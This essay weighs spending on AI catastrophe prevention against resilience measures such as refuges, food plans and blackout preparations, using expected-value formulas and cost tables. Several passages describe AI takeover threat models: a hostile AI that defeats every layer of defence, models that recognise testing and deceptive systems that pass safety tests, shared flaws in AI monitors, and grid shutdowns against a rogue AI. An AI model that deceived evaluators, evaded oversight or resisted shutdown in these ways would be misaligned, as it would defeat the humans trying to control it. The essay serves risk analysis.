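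An extreme version of the concern depends on how value changes with scale. Many people feel that a utopia ten times larger would be less than ten times better, but that a hell ten times larger would be about ten times worse. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, even a tiny chance of a hell spread across 10²² star systems could make humanity's survival bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a difficulty for the idea of an upper limit. The argument would also count against preventing extinction by any means, so it gives a funder no reason to choose refuges over alignment research.

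A more moderate version is harder to dismiss. Most of the reasons to expect an AI to harm people, such as its need for land and energy, are reasons to kill or ignore them. Deliberate cruelty would need some further purpose, so a hellish outcome is much less likely than extinction or a tolerable captivity. But it could be bad enough to outweigh them when outcomes are weighted by probability.

A negative u makes some refuges more valuable and others harmful. A refuge that helped survivors keep the AI from returning would be worth more, because v − u would be larger than v. With v at 0.8 and u at −0.5, v − u is 1.3. But a refuge that only kept a few thousand people alive until the AI captured them would turn an extinction worth 0 into an outcome worth −0.5. This favours refuges equipped to find and destroy what is left of the AI over refuges that only store food.

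The value of AI rule also affects prevention, because the formula counts every total loss of control as 0. If such a loss is worth t instead, the gain from prevention becomes

p × f × [1 − qR − (1 − q) × t].

With q at 0.2 and R at 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.9 when t is zero. It rises to 1.3 if t is −0.5 and falls to 0.66 if t is 0.3, so people have more reason to prevent AI rule the worse they expect it to be.

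### If another species could replace us

Extinction counts as 0 here, but that may be too low if another intelligent species could evolve, as Grilo expects after an asteroid impact. He gets his average wait of 132 million years by assuming that a new species would take 66 million years to evolve and that new extinction threats arrive equally often, so half of the attempts fail and the wait doubles. The chance that no such species appears within a billion years is then

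e^(−1,000/132) = 0.05%.

The result depends almost entirely on the average wait of 132 million years. If the wait averaged a billion years instead, the chance of no replacement would be 37 percent, and at 10 billion years it would be 90 percent.

Biologists disagree about which figure is closer to the truth. According to Big Think, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution tends to find the same solutions repeatedly. He points to crows that use tools and octopuses that escape from their enclosures as signs that human-level intelligence could evolve again. In the same article, Ord accepts that re-evolution offers some safety net but calls it "a much smaller chance than people imagine". Crows and octopuses have been clever for a long time without developing science, which supports Ord's view.

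Grilo exempts an AI that kills everyone and stays in control, since it would probably block any later species. The case for preventing a total loss of control would therefore keep its full weight.

The argument does apply if the AI dies with the people it depends on, and that is also when a refuge is most likely to be decisive. If another species would replace us 63 percent of the time, and its civilisation would be as valuable as ours, extinction in this case would be worth 0.63. A refuge that led to a recovery worth 0.9 would then gain only 0.27, or nothing on Grilo's own figures.

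Those who value humanity itself, or only the people alive now, have no reason to accept another species as a replacement. Even on an impartial view, the new species' civilisation might be worse than ours, and it would have to survive its own invention of AI. So re-evolution seems to deserve a small credit, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2, for extinctions that leave no AI in control, and none for extinctions that do.

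A reasonable range for u, averaged over all failed recoveries, is −0.1 to 0.3. The low end gives some weight to AI rule that is worse than extinction, and the high end assumes many of the survivors' descendants live tolerable lives on Earth. Anyone who values such lives highly should also value an imperfect recovery, so a low v rarely goes with a high u. So v − u ranges from about 0.2 to 1, a factor of 5, while s × d varies by a factor of 40.

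## How preparedness and prevention affect each other

Spending on preparedness can change what prevention achieves, and vice versa. A food plan might make a government more willing to cut the power to a rogue AI, while a safety test might catch only the AI systems that people could have defeated anyway. The formula can include these effects only if its user changes p, q and R together instead of one at a time.

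### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three defences that must all fail for humanity to die out. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. For AI, prevention includes alignment research and governance, response includes cutting off a rogue system, and resilience includes refuges and food plans.

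If P₁ is the chance that prevention fails, P₂ the chance that response then fails, and P₃ the chance that resilience fails after both, the probability of extinction is

P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are 10, 50 and 20 percent, the risk is 1 percent. Lowering P₁ by one percentage point reduces the risk to 0.9 percent, while lowering P₃ by one point reduces it only to 0.95 percent. But halving either of them halves the risk. In general, lowering P₁ by Δ lowers the risk by Δ × P₂ × P₃, which is Δ / P₁ of the risk. A funder should therefore compare the proportional cut that a dollar makes in each layer's chance of failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest asking which of the three chances one can halve the most times.

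This rule favours spreading money when returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of spending on prevention lowers its chance of failure by 3 percent, and each doubling of spending on resilience lowers its chance of failure by 1 percent. The best split is then about three dollars on prevention for every dollar on resilience. If people have so far spent thirty dollars on prevention for every dollar on resilience, all new money should go to resilience until the ratio reaches three to one. Only a large budget would get that far, so a small donor does better to choose one layer. The three authors therefore advise only large donors to spread their money.

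The rule can also be a reason to spend less on a layer. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, almost nothing can keep the damage from becoming global, so the rule implies spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food, but not on response. Recovery preparedness for AI has a milder version of this problem. An AI catastrophe destroys a share 1 − qR of the future's value, which is 0.9 if q is 0.2 and R is 0.5. Raising R to 1, which means a perfect recovery from every partial catastrophe, would lower that share only to 0.8, a cut of 11 percent. Prevention has no such ceiling. The ceiling limits the total benefit of preparedness, but the first few hundred million dollars could still be well spent.

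### An AI that defeats several layers at once

Multiplying the three layers' chances of failure is correct for any danger, as long as each chance is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Errors arise when people estimate each layer's chance without taking those earlier failures into account.

Suppose 5 percent of dangerous AI systems are capable enough to defeat all three layers, and each layer fails 5 percent of the time against the rest. Each layer then has an overall failure rate of just under 10 percent, and multiplying the three rates gives a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. The true chance is slightly over 5 percent, more than fifty times higher, because nearly all of it comes from the most capable systems. Halving the third layer's failure rate against the weaker systems would reduce its overall failure rate by about a quarter, but would reduce the risk of extinction by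 about a thousandth.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the risk from an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals, which may help explain why one system might get through every layer of defence. The risk is "unseen" because the developers don't know their system could behave this way. It grows by "leverage", in a few large steps that leave little chance to respond. It is also an "agency" risk, because the AI deliberately tries to reach everybody and can anticipate their plans for survival. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model interactions between layers, and for a hostile AI those interactions could matter more than anything else.

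Layers are also likely to fail together if they depend on the same technology. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), developers now use their own models to automate safety evaluation and oversight, although nobody has verified that the overseeing models are aligned. If the models used for testing and monitoring share a flaw, a dangerous system could pass its tests and then go undetected.

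The case for spreading money across layers of defence is therefore strongest when the layers would fail for different reasons. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher argues for safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it. Printed farming instructions have a similar advantage, because a mistake in the theory behind an alignment technique would not affect them.

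### Resilience as an aid to shutdown

Preparedness could help stop an AI from winning if it made leaders more willing to shut down the infrastructure the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expected the harm from it to be manageable.

Suppose a leader believes that a shutdown would kill 2 billion people but would certainly stop the AI, and that an AI takeover would kill all 8 billion. To minimise expected deaths, the leader should order the shutdown if the chance of a takeover is above 25 percent. If food and medical plans reduced the shutdown's toll to 1 billion, the threshold would fall to 12.5 percent. Both thresholds would be higher if the shutdown might fail. A lower threshold matters because early evidence is likely to be ambiguous, and waiting for certainty gives the AI more time. Gruetzemacher wants very high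 confidence before the most drastic shutdowns, but concedes that people may be unable to reach it quickly.

The 2021 industry model counts a deliberate blackout to stop a rogue AI among the ways to lose electricity. If the radios and printed instructions in the model made such a blackout survivable, they might also make it more likely to happen in time, a benefit the model leaves out.

The size of the benefit depends on how well the preparations work. If the poll's estimate of 40 percent less damage also applied to deaths, the leader's threshold would fall from 25 percent to 15 percent. With Sandberg's 3 percent, it would fall only to about 24 percent.

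A shutdown that kills a billion people is still a catastrophe, but it raises q by turning a total loss of control into a partial one. The gain is p × R times the increase in q. If p is 10 percent and R is 0.5, raising q by one percentage point gains 5 basis points. With the same p, a refuge with s × d of 1.2 percent gains 1.2 basis points if q is 0.2 and v − u is 0.5. Even a small effect on leaders' decisions could therefore be worth more than a refuge's entire contribution to recovery.

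There is very little evidence that the effect exists. Gruetzemacher argues from how decision-makers could be expected to reason, and offers no data on what they have done or say they would do. The incidents of 2026 are not a test of the effect, because people regained control without shutting down a power grid. He also notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, so leaders don't yet have food plans to reassure them. Researchers could run crisis exercises with officials, tell half of them about a credible food plan, and see whether that half orders a grid shutdown sooner than the other half.

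The argument also applies only when people have to make the decision. For accidental losses of control, in which no AI is working against the response, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading in a stock market crash. These don't depend on anyone's willingness to act, though preparations would still reduce the harm the cut-outs cause.

Leaders who are more willing to shut down networks would also make more mistakes. A government that acted on a false alarm could needlessly kill a billion people, and a person or an AI might fake the evidence for one. A government might also use shutdowns against its political opponents. Preparedness could therefore make false alarms more common, even though it reduces the deaths from each one.

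An effective shutdown might need many countries to take part, and some could survive it much better than others. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different places could withstand global catastrophes, finds that no place is resilient to all of them. These include large cyberattacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, which would do some of the same damage as a deliberate shutdown. Australia is resilient to the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation to continue. A country that feeds itself might agree to a shutdown that neighbours dependent on imported food would refuse.

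Gruetzemacher adds that resilience could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because a threat to shut everything down is credible only if people could live with the consequences. Deterrence would work only on a system that plans far enough ahead to consider the threat, and such a system might respond by waiting until it no longer depended on infrastructure that people control. There could then be fewer takeover attempts, but a larger share of them might succeed.

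### How each changes the value of the other

The expected value of the future is 1 − p × (1 − qR), so prevention and preparedness each make the other less valuable. Reducing p by a tenth also reduces the value of every refuge and food plan by a tenth, because they are less likely to be needed. Preparedness reduces the value of prevention by much less. With q at 0.2, preparations that raised R from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe from 0.9 to 0.88, or by about 2 percent.

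Recovery preparedness and work that raises q make each other more valuable. Power stations that people can always shut down by hand give survivors more chances to use a food store, and the food store makes those chances worth more. The same resources can also serve both purposes, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. A backup communications network could help people contain an AI and later help them rebuild.

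Moral hazard is a concern here too. Suppose a programme raises R from 0.5 to 0.51. With q at 0.2, an increase in the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to about 10.02 percent would cancel the whole benefit, and an increase that small would be impossible to measure. A company seems unlikely to take greater risks because a charity has bought some radios, but a government might allow a more dangerous system if it believed its emergency plans could cope with a failure. Preparations could also reduce risk-taking by making the danger seem more real.

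Some resilience measures could increase p more directly because, unlike a store of seeds, they can help attackers as well as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warns that this is true of AI tools for finding weaknesses in software.

Preparing for other disasters could help prevent an AI catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even a regional war can weaken humanity's defences by making countries less able to cooperate. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to the one where they crashed that pilots could not use the usual separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Similarly, a famine after a nuclear war might end cooperation on AI safety, and a food plan that kept governments working could preserve it. The resilience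 models leave out this benefit too, because they treat nuclear war and AI as separate problems.

### The selection effect

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a selection effect in which the chance of recovery falls along with the total risk. This effect depends on which catastrophes prevention stops.

The table shows an invented example in which two kinds of prevention each reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 7 percent, with R held at 0.5.

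| | Total catastrophes | Partial catastrophes | q | Expected loss of future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7% | 3% | 30% | 8.5% |
| After prevention that stops mostly partial catastrophes | 6% | 1% | 14% | 6.5% |
| After prevention that stops only total catastrophes | 4% | 3% | 43% | 5.5% |

In the second row, q falls by half even though the world is safer, so looking only at the chance of recovery would make prevention seem harmful. A higher q is not always an improvement either, because more partial catastrophes would also raise it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing total risk instead of the chance of recovery alone.

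In the second row, p × q falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, so a refuge would be worth a third as much. In the third row, p × q does not change, so a refuge would keep its full value. A funder considering preparedness therefore needs to know which kind of prevention others are paying for.

Safety testing could easily produce the second row. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that AI models can now often tell when they are being tested. Tests might still catch a weak or clumsy system, but one deceptive enough to pass would probably also be harder to stop after release. Limits on the most powerful systems could have the opposite effect, since those systems are the most likely to win permanently. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

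Stopping the recoverable failures could also remove warnings. A failed takeover attempt that killed thousands of people might lead governments to adopt rules that prevented a worse one. Disasters should still be prevented, and developers can preserve some of the benefit of these warnings by publishing what they learn from failures they catch in tests.

### Evidence that resilience measures work

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". They found little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI risks. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

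The evidence from other fields is better. Bengio and colleagues cite research on natural disasters, climate, health and business which suggests that preparation makes societies less vulnerable to failures of technology and helps them recover. But the rest of the world can still send help after most disasters, which might not be true after a global shutdown. Unlike a hurricane, an AI might also try to prevent the recovery.

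The measures they list for recovering from AI-related harms are also much more modest than those needed to rebuild a society. They include stocks of vaccines and antibiotics, offline copies of data, and procedures for correcting false information. These could help after some partial losses of control, but none would feed people through a long blackout or keep an AI from returning.

Preparations can also fail because of something outside the plan. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline employees could not get to work. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a society could keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to bring them together where people need them. A food plan could fail this way even if every part of it worked in a trial.

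More money has become available. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total. However, these sums are not evidence of results, and neither is specifically for recovery after a loss of control.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that case studies of AI incidents have improved people's understanding of how to respond. But it finds that unknown future incidents are hard to prepare for, and that people have yet to put many response plans into practice. Resilience improves through repeated attempts, which large disasters rarely allow. The institute therefore recommends learning from the smaller harms that AI is already causing.

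That would teach people little about living without electricity, which they could learn from trials. A government could pay a town to go without power for a week and see whether residents can follow the printed instructions and find the nearest radio. It could then repeat the trial with a team of hackers and saboteurs trying to disrupt the plan.

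## Where the break-even point lies

Nobody has run trials like these, so any comparison of preparedness with prevention has to rely on estimates. No experiment could measure the whole effect of either because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out, people cannot start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. The nearest substitute is to measure intermediate results, as those trials would.

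### The published estimates in one unit

Most of the figures in the table below come from earlier sections, but three are new. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that a typical AI safety researcher reduces existential risk by 31 millionths over a career. At $6 million per career, the figure used in the resilience papers, a billion dollars pays for 167 careers and reduces risk by about 50 basis points. *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* uses 3.95 basis points per billion dollars for effective altruist spending on catastrophic risks and the long-term future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* gives the median of several people's funding bars as about 2.2 basis points per billion.

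| Estimate | Basis points per billion dollars | Hazard addressed | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety submodel in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* | 18 from mean inputs (median 4) | AI | Simulation built on judgements |
| Impact List, AI safety | About 8 | AI | Chain of judgements |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | About 50 | AI | Forum estimate, converted at $6 million a career |
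| Work to slow AI down | 1,000 | AI | Forum comment without a calculation |
| Jones's baseline | 0.001 | AI | Economic model with an assumed effect |
| *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* | 4 | All catastrophic risks | Forum estimate |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's inputs | 300 to 8,000 | Nuclear war and crop failure | Simulation of a $40 million programme |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg's inputs | 1 to 80 | Loss of electricity | Simulation of a $50 million programme |
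| Resilient food pilots, Rethink Priorities | 4 | Nuclear winter | Quick model of a $10 million to $100 million project |
| Protective equipment, Rethink Priorities | About 40 | Pandemics | Quick model |
| Impact List, resilience | 0.6 to 1.3 | Mainly non-AI disasters | Chain of judgements |
| Grilo's bunker | 0.34 | Pandemics | Forecast and an assumed effect |
| Grilo's asteroid refuges | 6 × 10⁻¹² | Asteroids and comets | Calculation |
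| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | 0.05 | Pathogens | Deliberately cautious estimate |
| Rethink Priorities' funding bar | 2 (stricter bar: 10) | Any | Bar |
| Zhang's range | 1 to 10 | Any | Bar |
| *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* | 2.2 | Any | Median of several bars |
| *Thresholds 1* | 1 | Any | Median of commenters' thresholds |
| American government cost-benefit test | 0.006 | Any | Willingness to pay |

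The figure for protective equipment comes from Marie Buhl, who remarked that cheap, highly protective equipment looked about ten times as cost-effective as resilient food pilots. She thought her assumptions had, if anything, favoured the food pilots.

The bars and the willingness-to-pay threshold don't measure effects, so a funder can set them aside. The rates for the simulated programmes apply only to spending in the tens of millions of dollars. If the 95th-percentile rate from the survey version of the foods model held for a billion dollars, the gain would be 200 percentage points, which is impossible because it is twice the value of the whole future.

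The AI figures from the submodel, Impact List and *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* range from 4 to 50. They can be compared with each other because they measure effects on the same hazard, although they cover different work. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the site sorts all donations into 28 cause areas and gives each a single cost per life, so its figure of 8 is an average over many projects. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk from any source can also compare the AI figures with Buhl's, but only for the first hundred million dollars or so.

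None of the rows covers recovery from an AI catastrophe, so that figure has to come from the formula.

### Three cases for a billion dollars

A billion dollars would not pay to protect the American electricity grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, which Denkenberger and colleagues estimate would cost about $20 billion, or about $100 billion for the whole world. But it would pay for their radios and instructions and for the resilient food programme, which together cost about $100 million, and leave $900 million for refuges. In the calculation below, s and d describe this whole package. An evaluator of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* doubted that it makes sense to value single dollars, since a half-invented food may be worth nothing. Valuing the billion as a whole avoids most of that problem.

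Preparedness breaks even when it gains as much as prevention that removes a fraction f of the AI catastrophe risk, where

f = q × s × d × (v − u) / (1 − qR).

The inputs below are illustrative. Each case assumes a 50 percent chance of recovery without the new preparations, so R is halfway between v and u.

| | Strict | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable share, q | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
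| Survival, s | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Decisive chance, d | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Recovered value, v | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unrecovered value, u | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| v − u | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| q × s × d × (v − u) | 0.00003 | 0.0075 | 0.1008 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 − qR | 0.9775 | 0.835 | 0.67 |
| **Break-even f** | **0.003%** | **0.9%** | **15%** |

In the middle case, 30 percent of AI catastrophes are partial. The preparations survive half of those and rescue the recovery in a tenth of the cases they survive, which is 1.5 percent of all AI catastrophes. Each rescue raises the value of the future from 0.3 to 0.8, so the average gain per catastrophe is 0.0075. Preventing a catastrophe would gain 0.835 on average. To do as well, a billion dollars spent on prevention would have to remove 0.9 percent of the risk (0.0075 divided by 0.835).

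If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, spending the billion dollars on preparedness gains 0.03 basis points in the strict case, 7.5 in the middle case and 101 in the favourable case.

The favourable case is nearly 5,000 times better than the strict one, but it is very hard to believe. Its s × d is 24 percent, six times the top of the range that seemed reasonable for a refuge, and its q is 60 percent, above the 5 to 40 percent range. If we lower q to 40 percent and s × d to 4 percent but keep the other inputs, the break-even figure falls from 15 percent to 1.4 percent.

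Even the middle case is somewhat generous, with an s × d of 5 percent. It would be reasonable only if food plans and radios were much more useful than a refuge alone. For refuges, a better guess is a q of 0.2 and an s × d of 1 percent, with v and u as in the middle case. The break-even figure is then

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.11%.

This refuge case gains one basis point if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent.

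### How much risk a billion dollars of prevention removes

In the AI safety submodel, another $3 billion would double the total work and avert 3 percent of bad outcomes, so each billion averts 1 percent on average. The first billion does a little better because returns diminish:

3% × log₂(4/3) = 1.2%.

The submodel's multiplier of 2.3 for drawing others into the field would raise this to 2.9 percent. But their work also costs money, so about 1 percent is a fairer figure for comparing what society gets for a billion dollars.

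In the middle case, preparedness, at 0.9 percent, is almost as cost-effective as prevention. In the refuge case, it is about a ninth as cost-effective.

These figures are for a field that spends $3 billion in total. Donors had already pledged over $1 billion when the foods paper came out, and the paper suggested that $3 billion was conservative. The field is certainly larger in 2026. The table shows how much risk the next billion would remove at different totals if each doubling still averted 3 percent.

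| Total spending on AI safety | Risk removed by the next billion |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 1.2% |
| $6 billion | 0.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.4% |
| $30 billion | 0.14% |

The middle case breaks even when total spending reaches about $4.3 billion, and the refuge case at about $38 billion. Counting the field's spending as $3 billion rather than $10 billion therefore changes which approach is more cost-effective in the middle case, but not in the refuge case.

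The table extends the curve past $3 billion, the limit of its intended use in the resilience papers, and the 3 percent is only a judgement. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* uses a different one, giving alignment researchers a 10 percent chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter. It then divides this chance by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have far more than half the chance of 1,000, and proposed that each doubling of effort reduces risk by a fixed amount. Growing from one researcher to about a thousand takes ten doublings. If the 10 percent is spread evenly over them, each doubling averts 1 percent instead of 3, and every figure in the table falls by two-thirds.

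Impact List's estimate supports the opposite conclusion. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, 8 basis points is 0.8 percent of that risk, which is close to the submodel's figure for a $3 billion field.

A fair estimate is therefore that each billion dollars spent on prevention in 2026 removes 0.1 to 1 percent of the risk. The middle case is near the top of that range and the refuge case is near the bottom.

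### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its strict or favourable value.

| Input | Strict value | Break-even f | Favourable value | Break-even f | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.05 | 0.13% | 0.6 | 2.2% | 17 |
| d | 0.02 | 0.18% | 0.3 | 2.7% | 15 |
| s | 0.1 | 0.18% | 0.8 | 1.4% | 8 |
| v | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1.1% | 2 |
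| u | 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 1.1% | 1.2 |

The recoverable share, q, has the largest effect partly because raising it gives preparations more catastrophes in which to work and also makes the average catastrophe less bad, which lowers the value of preventing one. The chance of recovery without preparations has little effect by itself, since raising it from 10 to 90 percent moves the result only from 0.84 to 0.97 percent. It matters much more as a limit on d.

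The ranking depends on how wide a range one allows for each input. With the ranges from earlier sections, s × d varies by a factor of 40, q by a factor of 8 and v − u by a factor of 5, so the usefulness of the preparations is the largest uncertainty, ahead of the moral questions about what a recovered world is worth. Two people whose estimates of v differ by 0.2 will usually still agree on where the money should go, but they probably won't if they disagree about whether a refuge would change anything.

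The published sensitivity tests don't help locate the break-even point, because they vary only the resilience inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues found that their poll-based result for industry depended most on the long-term damage from a 10 percent loss of industry, and Sandberg's depended most on the programme's cost.

It is also much easier to learn about s than about q, which people can observe only in actual AI catastrophes. Before building a refuge, a funder could give investigators a few months to find the planned site. If they found it in a week, the refuge would have a poor chance of surviving an AI that was looking for it, and the funder could save most of a billion dollars by not building there.

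### Benefits in other disasters

So far the calculation has ignored everything except AI. But the food plan would also be useful after a nuclear war, the radios after a solar storm and the refuge during a pandemic. If H is the gain in the future's value from all these other uses, the break-even fraction becomes

f = [q × s × d × (v − u) + H / p] / (1 − qR).

The probability of an AI catastrophe no longer cancels. The lower it is, the more prevention it takes to match the same H.

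The resilience papers state how much each year of preparation is worth. On Sandberg's inputs, having the food programme a year sooner gains 0.8 basis points, and having the industry programme a year sooner gains 0.017. On the survey and poll inputs, the figures are 20 and 7. Over ten years of use, the estimates come to roughly the following:

| Hazard | Low estimate (basis points) | High estimate (basis points) |
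|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and crop failure | 0.15, from Buhl's inputs | 8, from Sandberg's inputs |
| Loss of electricity and industry | 0.2, from Sandberg's inputs | 70, from the poll |
| Pandemics (one bunker) | 0.07, from superforecasters' estimate of the risk | 7 to 20, from Snyder-Beattie's |

Both pandemic figures still rely on Grilo's weakly supported assumption that a bunker halves the risk of extinction. They should exclude any pandemic that an AI starts while trying to take over, because p × q already includes it.

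Buhl's and Sandberg's estimates for nuclear war differ mostly because they assume different levels of danger. Buhl puts the chance of a major nuclear war this century at 5 to 26 percent and the chance that a nuclear winter follows at 11 percent. She estimates the total existential risk from nuclear war at 18 basis points, while Sandberg's inputs imply a loss of 3.5 basis points every year. Buhl gives the pilots a 15 to 60 percent chance of establishing strong food plans, and expects such plans to remove 5 to 30 percent of the risk. Multiplying the midpoints by her total risk gives a reduction of about 1.2 basis points for the rest of the century, or 0.15 per decade.

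(At the $55 million midpoint of her cost range, 1.2 basis points would be about 20 per billion dollars, five times her published figure. She took the median of 11 runs of an unstable model that sometimes produced negative results, which may explain the difference.)

Other evidence suggests that Sandberg's estimate of 8 basis points is too high. *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* gives only a 20 percent chance that a large nuclear war leads to a nuclear winter. If Sandberg's estimate assumed that the winter would happen, accounting for this chance would reduce it to about 2. A comment on Buhl's post puts the gain from a worldwide solution to the food shocks of every sun-blocking disaster between 2024 and 2100 at 38 basis points, or 5 per decade. The commenter's range of −74 to 201 includes losses because food aid could increase the influence of countries with worse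 institutions, which is a very speculative reason to let people starve. The foods paper's published cost was also probably an underestimate and has since been raised, according to the reply to the Unjournal's evaluators.

Still, suppose that H is 8 basis points. The table shows the prevention needed to match a billion dollars of preparedness.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Strict case | Refuge case | Middle case |
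|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.17% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Without H, the three columns would be 0.003, 0.11 and 0.9 percent in every row. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, other disasters provide more than 99 percent of the benefit in the strict case, about 90 percent in the refuge case and half in the middle case. With H included, people who disagree about p may reasonably disagree about which option to fund. A funder who puts AI risk at 2 percent should prefer preparedness in all three columns, since prevention removes at most about 1 percent of the risk per billion. At 50 percent, prevention could be more cost-effective in the strict and refuge cases.

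If H is at the low end, about 0.4 basis points, it adds only 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points when p is 10 percent. That is still far more than the AI benefit in the strict case.

Most of H comes from food planning, the cheapest part of the package. On Sandberg's inputs, spending $40 million on food planning gains 8 basis points over a decade. Spending the same amount on prevention would gain less than 0.4 basis points if p is 10 percent and each billion dollars removes 1 percent of the risk. On Buhl's inputs, a $55 million food project gains 0.15 basis points over a decade, compared with about 0.5 for prevention. The case for the food programme therefore depends on which estimate of nuclear risk one accepts, and hardly at all on AI. The refuges, which take most of the billion dollars, need a separate justification.

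Adding H to the AI benefit also assumes that the hazards don't affect each other. The foods paper's reply to its evaluators lists several ways they might. Governments could put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Losing those factories would delay dangerous AI, so survivors saved by a food plan might face the AI risk later, with either more or less wisdom than before.

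### Building time and AI timelines

Preparations help only if they are ready before the catastrophe and still work when it comes. If w is the share of the AI risk that falls within their useful life, the AI benefit shrinks to w times its earlier value.

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July, the community forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. It sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark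 results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress. All these dates are for the technology, and a catastrophe could come well after it.

The next table assumes a food and radio plan that is ready at the start of 2029 and a refuge that opens at the start of 2031, as Grilo assumed for his bunker. Each lasts 20 years. The danger is equally likely to strike in any year of the period shown.

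| Period of danger | Share covered by the food and radio plan | Share covered by the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 50% | 0% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 100% | 75% |
| 2031 to 2070 | 45% | 50% |

Preparations are most worthwhile if the danger comes in the early to middle 2030s. If the fastest forecasts are right, a refuge would be worthless because it would open too late. Even opening one by 2031 would be quick for a building with no precedent. If the slowest forecasts are right, half of the danger comes after the equipment has worn out and the officials who knew the plan have retired, so someone would have to pay to renew the preparations.

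Short AI timelines also reduce the benefit of preparedness for other disasters, if advanced AI either ends those dangers or ends human control. With Sandberg's inputs, a food plan ready in 2029 gains about 3 basis points if such AI arrives at the end of 2032, and about 16 if it arrives 20 years after the plan is ready.

Short timelines have a less clear effect on prevention. The submodel includes the cost of whole careers, and a researcher who starts in 2027 may have only a few years to help. But if the world has done less safety work by the time the danger arrives, each extra piece of work adds proportionally more. Short timelines could help preparedness in one respect, because earlier and weaker systems are more likely to cause a catastrophe that people survive. This would raise q, but not enough to make up for an unfinished refuge.

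A funder who expects long timelines can wait. But the resilience papers recommend spending most of the money within a few years, since a nuclear war or solar storm could happen at any time, and then a smaller amount on upkeep. They add that the work could start quickly because the experts already exist, such as biofuel engineers who could turn plant fibre into sugar instead. On Sandberg's inputs, delaying the food programme by a year loses 0.8 basis points, so there is little reason to wait. For a refuge against AI, a funder who expects dangerous systems around 2050 could hold the money, watch how AI systems fail, and build in the 2040s with a better idea of what the refuge has to survive. A funder who expects them by 2032 would have to start building now or spend the money on something faster.
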